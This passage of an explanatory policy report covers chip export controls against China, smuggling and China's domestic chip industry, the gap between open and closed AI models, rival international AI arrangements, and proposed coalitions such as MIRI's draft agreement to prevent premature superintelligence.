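The Netherlands has kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019, after American pressure. In September 2024 it extended its controls to two older DUV models that the United States had been controlling directly. That December, the United States exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its broadest controls on foreign-made equipment because they had comparable rules.

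The arrangement is looser than CoCom in most respects. The three states have no common list or committee, and each can loosen its rules without the others' consent. They also carry the cost unevenly. China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, partly because Chinese factories were stockpiling the machines they could still buy. The Dutch government therefore gives up a large market for a policy that the United States designed and can change without consulting it.

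### Tighter, looser, tighter again

The United States has often changed its controls on chip exports to China. It tightened them in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, that complied with them. In April 2025 the United States required licences for the H20 as well, then relented in July. By then China no longer wanted to depend on the chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that China restricted H20 imports after the American restrictions ended.

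China can also exploit bottlenecks, since it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. In September 2025 BIS extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, and the following month China announced broad new controls on rare earths. Under a truce in November, the United States suspended the extension until 9 November 2026 and China agreed to license exports of rare earths and several other materials to American users, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. Barrett and Dannenberg's warning about retaliation against tariffs evidently applies to embargoes too.

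In January 2026 the United States loosened the rules further. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now review applications to export some chips to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and require buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

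The latest change tightened US controls by closing a loophole. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. They already needed a licence to receive such chips at their own foreign sites, according to guidance summarized by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), but a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese customer.

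On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule that puts more scrutiny on sales to data centres that rent out computing power. The rule took effect four days later and requires licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia has since told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. It also points out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad.

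### Smuggling

Many restricted chips have reached China anyway. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's *compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range, most of China's compute would have been smuggled.

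Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China. The first was to add up alleged diversions from court cases and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjust for false allegations and undetected smuggling. In the biggest case, prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The second method was to estimate how many dealers sell such chips in China and how much each sells. The medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close, but both methods depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI thinks the share detected could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

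Trade statistics also suggest evasion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nanos and colleagues, whose firm sells data on chip supply, put the suspicious trade in 2026 at about $11 billion or more. China's customs records do not separate AI servers from ordinary ones, so the estimate relies on price. The machines arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each, too much for ordinary servers.

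CoCom's members faced similar evasion, but propeller milling machines were large and only a few firms made them. Factories produce millions of AI chips each year, and thousands of companies buy them. Selling restricted chips is also legal inside China, so dealers there can advertise openly. The embargo still makes chips more expensive and their supply less certain. Resale prices can reach one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

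### What China can make for itself

Chinese factories are replacing some of what the embargo denies China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute after official Nvidia exports paused. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips in a new data centre, and that the government's plans call for $532 billion of investment over five years.

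Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against roughly 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's main 2026 chip has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300. A quarter of the chips at a seventh of the speed comes to about one twenty-fifth of the compute. They expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until at least 2030.

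The equipment controls explain much of this. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy EUV machines, so it cannot pack circuits as densely as TSMC does. A Chinese laboratory reportedly built a prototype EUV machine in 2025, but Somala and Bye do not expect domestic machines to make a difference before the 2030s. Huawei is compensating by making bigger chips and connecting thousands of them, which costs more and slows communication between them. Huawei also depends on foreign memory chips, and Epoch AI estimates that without them its output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028.

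Comparing the sizes of data centres gives a similar result. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the compute of about 81,000 H100s. The site is among China's largest, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about fourteen times as much compute.

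### A wide gap in compute, a narrow one in models

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes, according to Epoch AI's figures of October 2026. The gap seems to be widening. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, gives the American share as 78 per cent for the first half of 2026. These figures count chips by location, so Chinese companies that rent computers abroad have more compute than the 10 per cent suggests.

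The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller. The leading Chinese models are mostly *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the leading American ones are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay from when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, but the other comparisons in the table give longer delays.

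| Comparison with closed models | Delay |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Best open-weight model at cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

The four-month average comes from Epoch AI, and the cybersecurity figure for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. None of these figures exactly measures the gap between China and the United States, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and a Chinese company could have some too.

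The embargo is likely not the only cause of whatever gap there is, since American companies were ahead before October 2022 and have far more money. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, by Epoch AI's estimate, so they could not have bought as many chips even in an open market. The embargo may be one reason they earn less, since a company short of chips can serve fewer customers. But access to chips alone doesn't explain the differences in the table, because Amazon can buy any chip it likes and its model was further behind than Kimi.

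The small gap does not prove that the embargo failed. A company can train a strong model with a modest share of the world's compute, especially when others have shown which methods work. Much of the remaining compute goes to running models for customers and testing new ideas. A chip shortage may therefore first limit how many customers a company can serve, which benchmark scores do not measure.

### Learning from American models

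Chinese developers may also have narrowed the gap by *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

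Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

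The public evidence does not settle how much copying contributed. If the American official is right, the chip embargo has a gap that customs controls cannot close, because the outputs of a model used by millions can cross any border. But a developer that learns mainly from its rival's models can only follow closely behind them, and would have to find its own methods to get ahead. It also needs chips to train on what it has copied.

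### Do embargoes buy time or speed up self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls created the competitor they were supposed to prevent. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, called them a failure in May 2025 and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. Nvidia had an interest in selling more, but its share did fall. Before the controls, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Huawei's chips because Nvidia's were better. Now Huawei has guaranteed customers, whose money pays for better chips and whose engineers fix its software.

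Supporters reply that China was already trying to replace foreign chips. It set up a national fund for the industry in 2014, eight years before the American rule. They can also quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. If Somala and Bye are right, Huawei will stay about four years behind for the rest of the decade despite the extra investment.

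The two sides are partly describing different controls. The ban on chips gives Chinese buyers a reason to choose Huawei, while the ban on chipmaking machines limits how many good chips Huawei can deliver. An embargo on chips alone would probably have sped up the switch to Chinese chips much more. The United States could sell chips while withholding the machines, which is roughly what the January 2026 rule allows, but every chip sold would immediately add to China's compute.

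An embargo makes the three suppliers give up sales worth 30 a year in total. Suppose that the target would take 20 years to make its own machines if it could keep buying them, but only 8 under an embargo. The embargo then costs the suppliers 20 years of sales, or 600, and denies the target the machines for 8 years. It is worthwhile only if each year of denial is worth at least 75 to the suppliers together, compared with 30 if the embargo did not speed up substitution. Faster substitution therefore makes each year of denial more expensive, but a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power within a few years might still gladly pay.

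Lifting an embargo does not bring back the lost sales. China restricted Nvidia's H20 chip even when it could have bought it, and Hart reports that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even where licences exist. A supplier that has cut off a customer once may do so again, so the customer has reason to keep building its own industry.

Members also have to use the time an embargo gains them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. The best closed models had reached the same level of cybersecurity skill only six or seven months earlier, so software makers had about half a year to start delivering fixes faster before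 anyone with a suitable computer could download such a model.

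## How do today's AI agreements deal with the states outside them?

Export controls on chips affect China without its consent. States choose whether to sign other AI arrangements, and none of the main ones includes both China and the United States.

| Arrangement | Signatories | What they agree to | Notable outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 10 when it opened in September 2024, more since | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | China, Russia |
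| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 (August 2026) | Cooperate on AI, with a focus on poorer countries | United States |
| Pax Silica Declaration | 25 (August 2026) | Make the supply chains behind AI less vulnerable | China |
| AI Opportunity Statement | 35 (June 2026) | Favour growth over strict regulation of AI | China |
| September call | 21 (September 2026) | Press for stronger oversight of the most powerful models | United States, China |
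| San Francisco Declaration | 10 (November 2026) | Protect sensitive technology and infrastructure together | China |

Most of these signatories are not yet members in the strict sense, because they have not accepted a binding agreement. Only the first two arrangements are treaties. In November 2026, China became the first of the 38 founding states to ratify the second.

### The Council of Europe's convention

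The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on the subject, opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel, Norway and the European Union were among the first ten to sign, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in the first half of 2025.

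Members must ensure that public authorities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and that people can challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. Each member can apply the convention's rules to private companies or deal with those companies in some other way. The convention does not cover national defence, and it exempts national security and most research on systems not yet in use. It does not limit how powerful a model may be.

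The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members. No signatory had ratified it by the middle of 2025. The threshold is low, and no single state can keep the convention from taking effect, as North Korea can with the nuclear test ban. States that belong to the Council or helped negotiate the convention can sign it, but any other state needs an invitation, which requires the consent of every existing party. China would need one, as would Russia, which the Council expelled in 2022. A party can leave on about three months' notice without giving reasons.

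The convention encourages its members to help other states follow its rules and join, but members do not penalize states that stay out. This is sensible because outsiders do members little harm. If the United States never ratifies, Americans will have less protection against their own government's use of AI, but a Norwegian welfare office that buys American software will still have to meet Norway's duties under the convention. Most of the benefit of complying goes to a state's own people, so a non-member has little to free-ride on. The convention could therefore last for decades with few members, though those members have little reason to spend money or goodwill on recruiting more.

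### China's organization

Premier Li Qiang of China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization is based. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

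Nine more states had signed by mid-August, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). In November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) still put the number of founding members at 38. The organization is open to newcomers, at least in principle. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that more countries were welcome, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

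The agreement's stated aims are broad. According to Xinhua's summary, members are to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Guo said China would focus on practical cooperation and on building skills and capacity in developing countries. The organization is unlikely to ask its members for much restraint if it follows China's principles. In a July 2026 position paper, China wrote that every country has a right to choose its own path in digital technology and that others should respect its "digital sovereignty". That principle would make it hard to forbid a member from building a certain kind of AI.

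States outside WAICO lose little, because China already gives non-members much of what they might want from joining. Anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen models, whether or not their government has signed. ChinaTechNews puts Qwen's downloads at more than three billion in six months, against 418 million for Google's Gemma models and 227 million for Meta's Llama across 2026. China has also promised 5,000 places on AI training courses to developing countries in general, not just members. Joining mostly gives a government a voice in the organization and some goodwill in Beijing, and requires it to give up very little.

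### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals to chips and energy. The other founders were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF (2026), a technology policy institute in Washington. India signed the declaration in February 2026 and the Philippines in April, and by August it had 25 signatories.

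Signing the Pax Silica declaration creates no legal duties. Tao reports in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026) that the European Commission called it a political statement. A state can therefore leave by announcing that it no longer agrees, or stay and do nothing. Some governments still think the drawbacks of joining are too great. France has been among the sharpest critics, describing the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

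The United States offers signatories investment and closer commercial ties. The Philippines, for example, has set aside a 4,000-acre economic zone for the initiative's first "AI-native" industrial hub, according to the Asia Society (2026). In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund. But Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that the announcement did not itself appropriate any money, and that the records it examined do not show how much Congress has approved or the department has spent.

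One planned project could eventually put outsiders at a disadvantage. In August the State Department invited bids for up to $50 million to build a cargo verification system, beginning in Panama. Qualifying shipments would pass through customs faster. If a company's chance of qualifying came to depend on whether its home country had signed, the system would act as a mild trade penalty on non-signatories.

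In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Most agreements in this field call for some form of restraint by states, but this one calls for states to avoid restricting their companies too much. Although it is only a statement, the 35 governments have taken a public position that would be awkward to reconcile with a later agreement to limit AI.

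### The accord of November 2026

The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 is more ambitious. The State Department lists ten governments: the seven founders of Pax Silica, plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Early reports, such as EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), counted nine.

Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories will use a common framework to identify technologies that would give a hostile state a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. They will do the same for the infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, such as ports, power grids and communications networks. They also want stronger enforcement of each country's own protective laws and propose five working groups to turn these aims into policy.

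The declaration refers to economic coercion and "non-market" practices, the usual terms for American complaints about China, but does not name China. In Kant's terms, the signatories have made promises only about their own conduct, so they claim no authority over China, however much they hope to affect it.

凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) notes that the signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China. Each government can therefore still sell whatever its own law permits. If the working groups produced a common list, the signatories would start to resemble CoCom.

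European governments saw that the declaration could later demand more. Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries worried about vague definitions and losing the freedom to make their own rules. They also disagreed with the United States over the word "superintelligence", which American officials now seem to use for advanced AI in general. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days. On 24 November, Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a critical article in a Chinese state newspaper, still referred to the United States and nine other participants.

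The three American-led texts seem to show the trade-off between breadth and depth. The vaguest has 35 signatories, the supply-chain declaration has 25, and the one that might lead to joint controls has only ten. But the comparison is rough, because the United States gathered the ten at a small retreat, and other states may not have had a chance to sign or may still be deciding.

### A call without the two leading powers

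In September 2026, shortly before the UN General Assembly's annual meeting, Finland and Norway called for control of *frontier* AI, the most powerful models. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reports that 21 countries, including the Netherlands, supported stronger international oversight, but the United States and China did not.

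A call has no terms for joining or leaving and gives its supporters no duties. Its success depends almost entirely on the states outside it, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all the models it concerns. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a similar problem, since no nuclear-armed state has signed it. The call's supporters have some influence, such as Dutch control over exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, but the call does not commit the Dutch government to use that control.

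Finland, Norway and the Netherlands have also joined Pax Silica, so they work with the United States on supply chains while asking for oversight that it has not supported. These positions are compatible, since a government can want both secure supplies of chips and limits on what companies build with them. But they show that, besides the division between the American and Chinese groups, some of the states closest to the United States disagree with it about how strictly to control AI.

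### Why the lack of exits tells us little

None of these arrangements has had a publicized withdrawal, but they are very young, so this is weak evidence of stability. If states left them at the rate Schmidt found for multilateral treaties, the roughly 140 signatures in the table would produce about one exit over several decades.

They also require little of their signatories. Suppose the ten states in the earlier example sign an agreement that requires 1 unit of effort from each, the amount each would choose anyway. All ten can join and none gains by leaving, so the agreement is stable, but total effort stays at 10 units.

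Outsiders have little to free-ride on in most of today's AI arrangements, because hardly any signatory has accepted limits that require much sacrifice. WAICO offers cooperation and training, Pax Silica offers investment, and the September call is a statement of opinion. The Council of Europe's convention requires more, but many of its likely members already have laws that meet much of what it requires.

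A better test would come if the San Francisco working groups agreed on a shared list of technologies to withhold from China. The Netherlands, for example, could lose a good part of ASML's sales to China under stricter controls. European governments hesitated in November, before anyone had proposed a list, which suggests that some of them expect such losses. Their hesitation is better evidence of how a demanding agreement would fare than the fact that no member has left.

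### Members of one group, outsiders to the other

A state is either inside or outside a climate treaty. With two rival AI groups, WAICO and Pax Silica, a state outside one may have signed the other, and some states are in both. Kazakhstan signed WAICO's founding agreement in July 2026, weeks after Helberg announced that the country would join Pax Silica.

Many governments want to keep such a choice open. According to the Asia Society, Singapore and the Philippines were the only Southeast Asian states in Pax Silica by June 2026. Indonesia and Laos signed up to WAICO the following month. A country that buys American chips and runs Chinese open-weight models has little to gain by offending either supplier.

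The State Department wanted to limit this. In August 2026 ChinaTechNews reported on a draft letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that warned them against "duplicative initiatives" and said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft named neither China nor WAICO, but it almost certainly meant WAICO. It was undated, and the department had not sent it by the middle of August. WAICO had 38 founding members in both August and November, so there is no sign that American pressure made any of them withdraw. The pressure may have discouraged others from joining, since nine states had signed in the first month but the total did not grow between August and November.

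Whether such an ultimatum works depends on how much the state receiving it gains from each group. Suppose a state gains 5 from the American group and 3 from the Chinese one, for a total of 8 if it belongs to both. If the United States makes it choose, it stays in the American group and gives up the 3. A state with the opposite gains leaves the American group instead. The United States loses that state and annoys the other, so it comes out ahead only if it gains enough from weakening WAICO to outweigh both effects.

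It might, if a state in both groups could pass sensitive technology from one to the other. But the letter's recipients had signed only a statement, which gave them no particular benefit that the United States could take away. To make its demand credible, the United States would have to threaten to withhold something they value more, such as licences to buy advanced chips.

Competition also limits what each group can ask of its members. A group without a rival can tell a reluctant state to accept its rules or go without the benefits. When there are two groups, the state can join the other instead, so each leader has reason to offer more and demand less. This benefits the governments being courted and can make both groups larger, but it works against any agreement that requires real sacrifices from its members.

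The problem is worse for agreements to limit the most powerful models. If one group accepted such limits and the other did not, the first would face a free-rider that is backed by many states and might also be a military rival. Each group would want the other to go first. Unlike a single holdout, a rival group can also offer its members technology and markets, which weakens any penalty the first group might impose.

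### Building blocks or hostile blocs?

An optimist would say that universal rules usually start in small groups. A few governments test a set of rules, others copy what works, and the groups eventually merge or connect. The Carnegie Endowment's picture of overlapping AI institutions, some open to everyone and some not, is consistent with this. The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent, since every state eventually joined it.

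Critics think that rival groups make a common agreement harder to reach. When asked about the San Francisco Declaration, China's Foreign Ministry said that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles or draw ideological lines in AI. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies accused Washington of drawing "a digital curtain" to split the world market. These critics have an interest, as China is building its own group. But the worry applies whoever raises it, because once officials, companies and budgets depend on a group, the people involved have a reason to defend its separate rules.

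The history of another Council of Europe treaty supports both views. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime opened for signature in 2001 and grew from a mostly European agreement to about 80 members, including the United States and Japan. Russia and China stayed out. Russia objected to its rules on cross-border access to data and campaigned for a rival treaty at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted one in December 2024. Yet the new treaty is open to every state, and its drafters took many of its provisions from the Budapest text.

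Much depends on whether the main outsider could join without defeating the group's purpose. The Montreal Protocol's members wanted every producer of CFCs to take part. Pax Silica's participants want to depend less on China, so admitting China would defeat much of the group's purpose. WAICO could admit the United States more easily, since its aims are general and China says it welcomes new members. But the United States has shown no interest in joining an organization that its main rival proposed and hosts.

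The building-block view is therefore more plausible for the Council of Europe's convention than for Pax Silica, and more plausible for particular technical rules than for whole organizations. For example, two rival groups might separately adopt similar tests for dangerous capabilities and later recognize each other's results without merging.

### The United Nations' dialogue

The United Nations gives both groups a place to meet. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 independent experts to assess research on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every state. The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, the same month that China founded WAICO in Shanghai, and the second is planned for New York in 2027.

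Unlike WAICO and Pax Silica, the dialogue includes all states, but it creates no obligations. Governments discuss the subject and the chairs write a summary. The Assembly also limited both UN bodies to non-military uses, so they cannot address the military rivalry that makes restraint most difficult. All states have a place in this arrangement, as Kant thought they should, but it has no law or judge to settle their claims.

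A forum of this kind can still help a little with assurance. The panel gives governments a common account of what AI can do and its risks, which neither side can easily dismiss as the other's propaganda. It cannot inspect a laboratory or find out whether a company is secretly training a larger model, so it provides much less assurance than the nuclear inspectors do. At most, it might help states agree on what inspectors would need to look for.

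The UN also has to work with a reluctant United States. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. China publicly takes the opposite position and presents its AI organization as faithful to the UN Charter. But China also insists on digital sovereignty, so it is unclear whether it would accept a UN limit on its own models.

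## Could a coalition without every state hold back dangerous AI?

No AI agreement that states have signed so far limits how powerful a system they may build. Several proposed agreements would, and they all face the same objection. Members that stop developing more powerful AI give up progress that non-members can still make. If a non-member then builds a *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks, the members' restraint may only have given that state the lead. If nobody can control the system, the members will suffer along with everyone else, even if they kept to the agreement. Safety from an uncontrollable superintelligence would then be a weakest-link good, meaning that a single holdout can destroy it for everyone.

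The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization, expects a superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. It accepts much of this objection, conceding that under a partial agreement the cautious states slow down while the reckless ones race ahead. It also expects non-members to cause trouble before they finish building anything. A member could secretly move research to a non-member's territory, and a few emigrating experts could greatly strengthen a small programme there. Monitoring outsiders is also expensive, especially at the start, when few members share the cost of watching many states.

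### Why a state might build anyway

Governments often describe restraint in AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, used the phrase about limits on military AI, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence instead presents a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that both hold back and builds only because it fears the other will. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for racing, then a race could provoke a war between great powers, and the winner could still lose control of what it built.

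Which description is right depends on how likely the builder is to lose control. Suppose one of two rival states builds a superintelligence. If it keeps control, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If it loses control, which happens with probability *p*, each state loses 100. A state that builds alone can therefore expect 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*. If both hold back, each gets 0, so building alone is better only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Above that, a state prefers to hold back as long as its rival does. But if the rival is building anyway, the state does better to join the race, because the danger is the same either way and it might win.

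Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent. With these invented payoffs, two governments whose estimates differed only slightly could therefore face different dilemmas. Inspections can reassure a state that fears its rivals, but they would not stop one that puts the risk at 1 per cent and wants the prize. Members would have to deny that state the means to build dangerous AI or impose penalties that outweigh the prize.

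| Proposal | Who starts it | Pressure on non-members | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | The United States and China | Chip controls, then sanctions | Allowed as a last resort |
| Middle-powers proposal | States with 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | Trade bans, rising to full economic isolation | Claimed as self-defence in extreme cases |
| Certification scheme | A core group of states | Limits on trade in chips and AI products | Not part of the scheme |
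| Universal Global Peace Treaty | As many states as possible | Mainly persuasion | The treaty aims to end war |

### MIRI's draft

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and his colleagues at MIRI would ban the development of superintelligence until states agree that it is safe. It limits training runs by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Members would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are strict enough that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would have been prohibited. MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that by 2025 about 30 models had taken more than ten times the 10²⁴ limit.

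Members would enforce the limits by monitoring chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility within 120 days. A smaller group could stay unmonitored, because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Members would also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient, since better methods would let a developer do more with the chips it has.

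Under the draft, members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse them to everyone else. Even a member could buy chipmaking machines only if the United States and China both agreed, because the drafters worry that a state might join, build a chip industry and then leave. Non-members could still rent computing power inside member states, under monitoring. MIRI expects non-members' own chips to wear out or become obsolete, leaving a shrinking share of the world's AI hardware outside the agreement.

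Members and their citizens could not fund, teach, host or equip banned research anywhere in the world. Members would also have to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures to prevent such research in non-member states. A member could therefore stay out of a confrontation with a non-member, but could not protect the non-member from these measures.

The rewards for joining include the use of members' computers for approved purposes, technical help, and, for poorer countries, a smaller share of the monitoring costs. MIRI also suggests, without citing an article of the draft, that members ban imports of AI services from non-members so that foreign companies cannot undercut members' companies by ignoring safety rules.

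If a non-member works towards superintelligence, Article XII provides for trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, members could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its facilities. They would have to explain each action publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and they could not use it to annex territory or change a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

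The design uses the chip industry's bottlenecks well. If China, the United States and their close allies all joined, it would be a long time before any outsider could make chips near the leading edge. Scher and colleagues expect such a coalition to attract nearly every other state, which is plausible because most countries with many AI chips depend on trade with China, the United States or both.

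Bringing the two powers together is the hard part, since none of today's main AI arrangements includes both. The drafters acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. In the scenario in MIRI's *Summary*, the two governments start by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each tracks the chips in its own territory. They then set up secure channels between officials and give advance notice of large training runs. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, is another difficulty because China would object to it joining as a state. The draft suggests copying an existing arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

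MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that some actors want superintelligence too much for threats to deter them, so a coalition's members must be able to stop them. It compares the proposal to wartime alliances between rivals, such as Britain and the Soviet Union against Germany. The comparison explains why enemies might cooperate, but Churchill embraced the Soviet Union after Germany had attacked both countries. A superintelligence might give no such warning, and governments would have to act on a danger that many of them still doubt.

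### Starting without the superpowers

A second proposal would start without either superpower. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* attributes it to Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organizations. The fear behind it is that middle powers can neither win a race to superintelligence nor expect the winner to respect their independence, so they would band together and press the United States and China to accept limits like those in MIRI's draft.

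The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. This minimum participation clause protects the first signatories from confronting a superpower alone. On recent figures, the European Union and India together would just about meet both thresholds. But the thresholds are a poor measure of influence over AI, because a group could reach them without the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, whose companies make things that AI developers can't easily buy elsewhere.

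Members would ban exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. Penalties would increase with each more dangerous step in a non-member's research, from targeted sanctions to broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. Members would impose each penalty jointly, so that the target could not retaliate against one member without facing the rest. In extreme cases they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

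The hope is that membership becomes more attractive as the coalition grows. Eventually one superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last holdout would face most of the world. Barrett and Dannenberg's model supports part of this, but in the model a coalition needs a majority once non-members retaliate. A coalition with 20 per cent of world GDP is well short of that, and smaller than the United States alone, which has about a quarter.

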